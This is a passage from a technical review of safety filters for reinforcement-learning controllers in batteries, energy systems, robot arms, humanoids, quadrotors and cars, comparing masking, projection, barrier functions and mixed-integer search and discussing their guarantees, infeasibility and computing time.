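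Batteries can have the same problem. The battery studied by Chen and colleagues holds 10 megawatt-hours and must stay at least 2 per cent charged. If it is discharging at full power, the ramp limit forces it to continue at 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of full power over the next four hours, which uses half of its capacity. If it is less than 52 per cent charged at that point, it will have to break either the ramp limit or the minimum charge limit, even if every earlier step was allowed.

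### Conditions for a guarantee

The braking rule depends on an accurate model of the brakes. If a wet road limits braking to 6 metres per second squared, a car that starts with the minimum braking of 1.73 hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. To cover wet roads, the rule has to assume the lowest maximum deceleration that can occur.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, state such conditions for a predictive safety filter. At each step, the filter simulates a plan of several actions and looks for one that begins close to the policy's proposal. The guarantee requires that

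- the true next state differs from the model's prediction by an error within a known bounded set;
- every state that the plan could reach under such errors satisfies the constraints;
- the plan ends in a set of states where a fallback controller can keep the system indefinitely.

If the filter finds such a plan once, it can follow that plan to the end and then switch to the fallback controller, so it always has an admissible action.

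The fallback depends on the machine, because stopping is not always safe. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) uses a planner that stops a robot arm before it can hit anyone nearby. A quadrotor cannot switch off its motors in mid-air, and *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a real flight that ended with the quadrotor hovering in front of a dead end. A power system has to keep supplying its customers.

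In driving, *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that computes every place the surrounding vehicles could occupy and masks lane changes that would cross these areas. If no safe action remains, adaptive cruise control takes over. *SECRM-2D* (2024) trains a DDPG agent whose output always maps to an acceleration that satisfies the safety formulas, and keeps the car in its lane if a lane change is impossible. In the lane-change experiment described earlier, Kalweit and colleagues define driving straight as always safe, so at least one action is always allowed. However, driving straight is safe only if the separate controller brakes in time.

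A safety filter can also end up with an empty set when the machine could still be saved. For a joint approaching its position limit, the barrier condition of Muraccioli and colleagues in its critically damped form is

$$\ddot q \le -\lambda \dot q + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\,(q_{\max} - q).$$

With $\lambda = 10$, a joint turning at 2 radians per second, 0.4 radians from its limit, has to slow down at 10 radians per second squared. If its motor can decelerate it at only 8, no action satisfies both the barrier and the torque limit, although the joint could still stop within 0.25 radians. A smaller $\lambda$ can avoid this by making the joint slow down earlier.

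### Exact search in energy systems and warehouses

Decisions in energy systems are often minutes or hours apart, which leaves time for the mixed-integer search described earlier. *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Hou, Vergara and colleagues, 2023) applies this search to a simulated system with three generators, a battery and solar panels. Supply must equal demand every hour, and the main grid can cover a difference of at most 30 kilowatts.

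MIP-DQN trains with an actor, much as DDPG does, and only penalises power imbalance during training. Afterwards, the operator discards the actor and chooses actions by solving a mixed-integer programme over the Q-network, with the power balance and the generators' ramp limits as constraints. At the end of training, the agent missed the balance by 12 ± 15 kilowatts, compared with 65 ± 99 for DDPG. On 30 new simulated days, the mixed-integer programme met the balance exactly.

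MIP-DQN's schedules cost 13.7 per cent more than an optimum that assumes perfect knowledge of the next 24 hours, compared with 31.5 per cent more for TD3 and 47.3 per cent more for DDPG. TD3 and DDPG also failed to balance supply and demand. MIP-DQN took 17 seconds and the others less than 5. It is unclear whether these times cover one day or all 30, but even if they cover only one, MIP-DQN takes about 0.7 seconds per decision, which is negligible for an hourly schedule.

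Hou, Salazar Duque and colleagues (2023), in *A Constraint Enforcement Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, extended the approach to five batteries in a simulated distribution network, where the voltage must stay within 5 per cent of its nominal value. They tested each algorithm both with its actor and with the mixed-integer search (MIP), over 30 days with a decision every 15 minutes.

| Algorithm | Cost above the optimum | Voltage violations | Time for 96 decisions |
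|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 28.5% | 33 | 16 s |
| MIP-TD3 | 13.2% | 0 | 57 s |
| DDPG | 34.3% | 45 | 16 s |
| MIP-DDPG | 10.4% | 0 | 43 s |

The two agents in each pair train the same way, so better training is unlikely to explain the gap in cost. Hou and colleagues say that the standard agents failed to use all the batteries and attribute this to gradient ascent, which is consistent with the earlier analysis of local maxima. However, the mixed-integer version adds both the constraints and an exact search. Projecting the actor's output onto the same constraints would show how much of the improvement comes from each.

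The zero-violation result also depends on a network model. The published optimisation problem includes the voltage limits but not the power-flow equations that link battery power to voltage, so it does not specify how the solver predicts the voltage. A poor prediction would allow actions that violate the limits in the real network.

Researchers have used similar searches for inventory control. *Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (2021) chooses orders by using integer programming to optimise a neural value function, with linear limits on the orders, in problems where rewards are uncertain. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026) instead uses a differentiable projection and notes that exact search takes more computation as the network grows.

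### Masking and projection in battery trading

Chen and colleagues tested masking and projection on the same trained PPO agents, so their study helps separate what an agent proposes from what the battery executes. Each hour, the agent picks one of 21 power levels. The mask enforces limits on charge, power and ramping, with projection as a backup. The full controller also includes economic advice that favours leaving the battery idle when expected profits are too small.

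The table shows averages over five agents for April to June 2020, when electricity prices varied little. Each agent made 6,720 decisions in the test, and profits are for two weeks.

| Version | Profit | Inadmissible proposals | Ramp violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, projection and advice | $18.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection and advice | $17.28 | 2,259 | 0 |
| Advice only | $14.31 | 2,257 | 23 |

Without the mask, a third of the proposed actions were inadmissible. Agents trained with a mask may never learn to avoid such actions. Projection was enough to prevent ramp violations and earned only 76 cents less than masking, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation of $10.33 between agents.

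The agents hardly used the battery, however. On average they moved 2.18 megawatt-hours in two weeks, equivalent to less than one hour at full power. The ramp-down trap described above therefore had little chance to occur, and the absence of violations is weak evidence that the mask would prevent them if the battery were used more heavily.

Model predictive control, which plans the next 24 hours at every step, earned more than PPO with the same forecasts and an allowance for battery wear. It made $22.94 in this period, compared with $18.04 for PPO, and $36.77 in the preceding months, compared with $30.59. The gap in the later period is only about one standard error, but the results are no reason to prefer PPO.

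### Filters on physical robots

Muraccioli and colleagues tested their filter on a real robot arm and a real humanoid, using already trained policies. The arm, a Kinova Gen3 with seven joints, used a PPO policy trained without safety constraints. In normal conditions, the filter changed the arm's path by no more than the 0.5-millimetre tolerance. When the arm started in a different posture from the one used in training, the policy alone exceeded a joint limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, but with the filter the arm stayed within its limits.

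The humanoid, a Unitree H1, had a walking policy trained to respect limits on torque and joint position, among others. The filter has two versions. One stays as close as possible to the policy's torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would cause. These are violations per second on the real robot:

| Limit | Policy alone | Torque version | Acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
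| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque version reduced violations by 92 per cent, but nearly all of this reduction was in torque violations, which clipping each motor's command to its limit would presumably also have removed. Compliance with the joint-speed limits, which requires the barrier function, improved only slightly in one version and got worse in the other. In simulation, both versions removed every violation.

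Model errors probably explain much of the difference. The robot's official model was wrong about its mass by more than 8 kilograms, or over 10 per cent. The researchers improved the model and estimated the remaining disturbances during the run, but this estimate lags when a foot hits the ground. They prove that if disturbances change the acceleration by at most $\bar\delta$, a joint that starts within its speed limit exceeds it by at most $\bar\delta/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$ and disturbances of up to 5 radians per second squared, the joint could exceed its limit by up to 0.5 radians per second. This guarantee does not hold if the filter finds no admissible action.

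In simulations on uneven ground, the infeasibility rate was about 5 per cent for the torque version and 11 per cent for the acceleration version. When the problem was infeasible, the robot either damped its joints or returned to the original policy with clipped torques. Neither fallback has a formal guarantee, and neither significantly changed how long the robot kept walking.

#### Training a quadrotor with its filter

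Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared PPO agents trained in simulation with and without a predictive safety filter, then flew them on a small Crazyflie quadrotor with the filter active. The aircraft had to follow a figure-eight path within limits on position, speed and tilt.

An agent trained with the filter and a penalty on corrections scored 316.1 out of 375 on the real quadrotor. An agent trained without the filter but with a penalty on violations scored 311.7, and one trained with neither scored 263.5. Training with the filter thus gave a much higher score than ignoring the constraints, but only a slightly higher one than using an ordinary penalty. During training for these flights, the three agents violated the constraints in 6.3, 14.3 and 47.7 per cent of steps respectively.

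The flights did not meet the conditions for a strict guarantee. The largest measured model error was 0.127, but the researchers treated the larger errors as outliers and set the filter's error bound to 0.052. They also let the filter violate constraints, with a penalty, so that it would always find a solution. These choices made the flights possible, but they mean that the filter could allow a violation. The published results for the real flights cover tracking and smoothness but not the number of violations.

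In a separate simulation of a faster path, the same type of agent scored 214 with its filter and 31 without it. All agents violated constraints without the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) trains a humanoid to climb stairs using filtered actions and safety rewards, then deploys the policy without a filter. This saves computing time, but safety then depends on what the policy has learned, and the quadrotor results show that a policy can come to rely on its filter instead.

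### Computing time

A filter has to finish before the next command is due. On the humanoid, the whole calculation took 0.35 milliseconds on average, well within the 2.5 milliseconds between commands. The mixed-integer search in the distribution network took about half a second per decision, roughly 200 times that interval, but this would be fast enough for most battery schedules.

*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows that a more elaborate barrier filter can run on a flying robot. In three real flights, the onboard computer ran the filter at 250 hertz, which left 4 milliseconds to compute each command. A conventional controller proposed the actions, so the flights did not test the filter with a learned policy.

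*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a robot arm to work near a person and replaced some actions early to avoid emergency stops. This cut safety interventions in simulation about tenfold, to around 0.25 per cent. However, the calculation sometimes took much longer than usual because the program could not find a replacement action. Average times can hide these delays, so a real machine needs a time limit and a fallback that is ready when the limit expires.

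### Hazards outside the model

A filter protects only against the hazards that its constraints describe. In the simulated tests of the humanoid with fast walking commands, the filter prevented all violations of the joint and collision limits, yet every filtered run ended in a fall, typically after about three seconds. The unfiltered policy usually broke a limit even sooner, so the filter was useful, but its constraints did not include balance, and the absence of violations did not mean that the robot was safe.

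The quadrotor in the 2026 flights received the exact positions of nine cylindrical obstacles and its own position from a motion-capture system. An obstacle missing from this data would not have produced a constraint. The arm trained near a person encountered recorded human movements, and a real person may move differently. To reveal such gaps, researchers would have to change the mass, the sensors or the obstacles without updating the filter, since more test runs under the same assumptions would not reveal them.

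The studies also do not show that one method is generally better than another. The battery and the humanoid differ in constraints, time limits and the consequences of a mistake, and each study chose its own baselines. Muraccioli and colleagues name broader comparisons as future work. For driving, *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* notes that most studies of masking either use simulators unrelated to driving or apply fixed rules that ignore the vehicle's current state.
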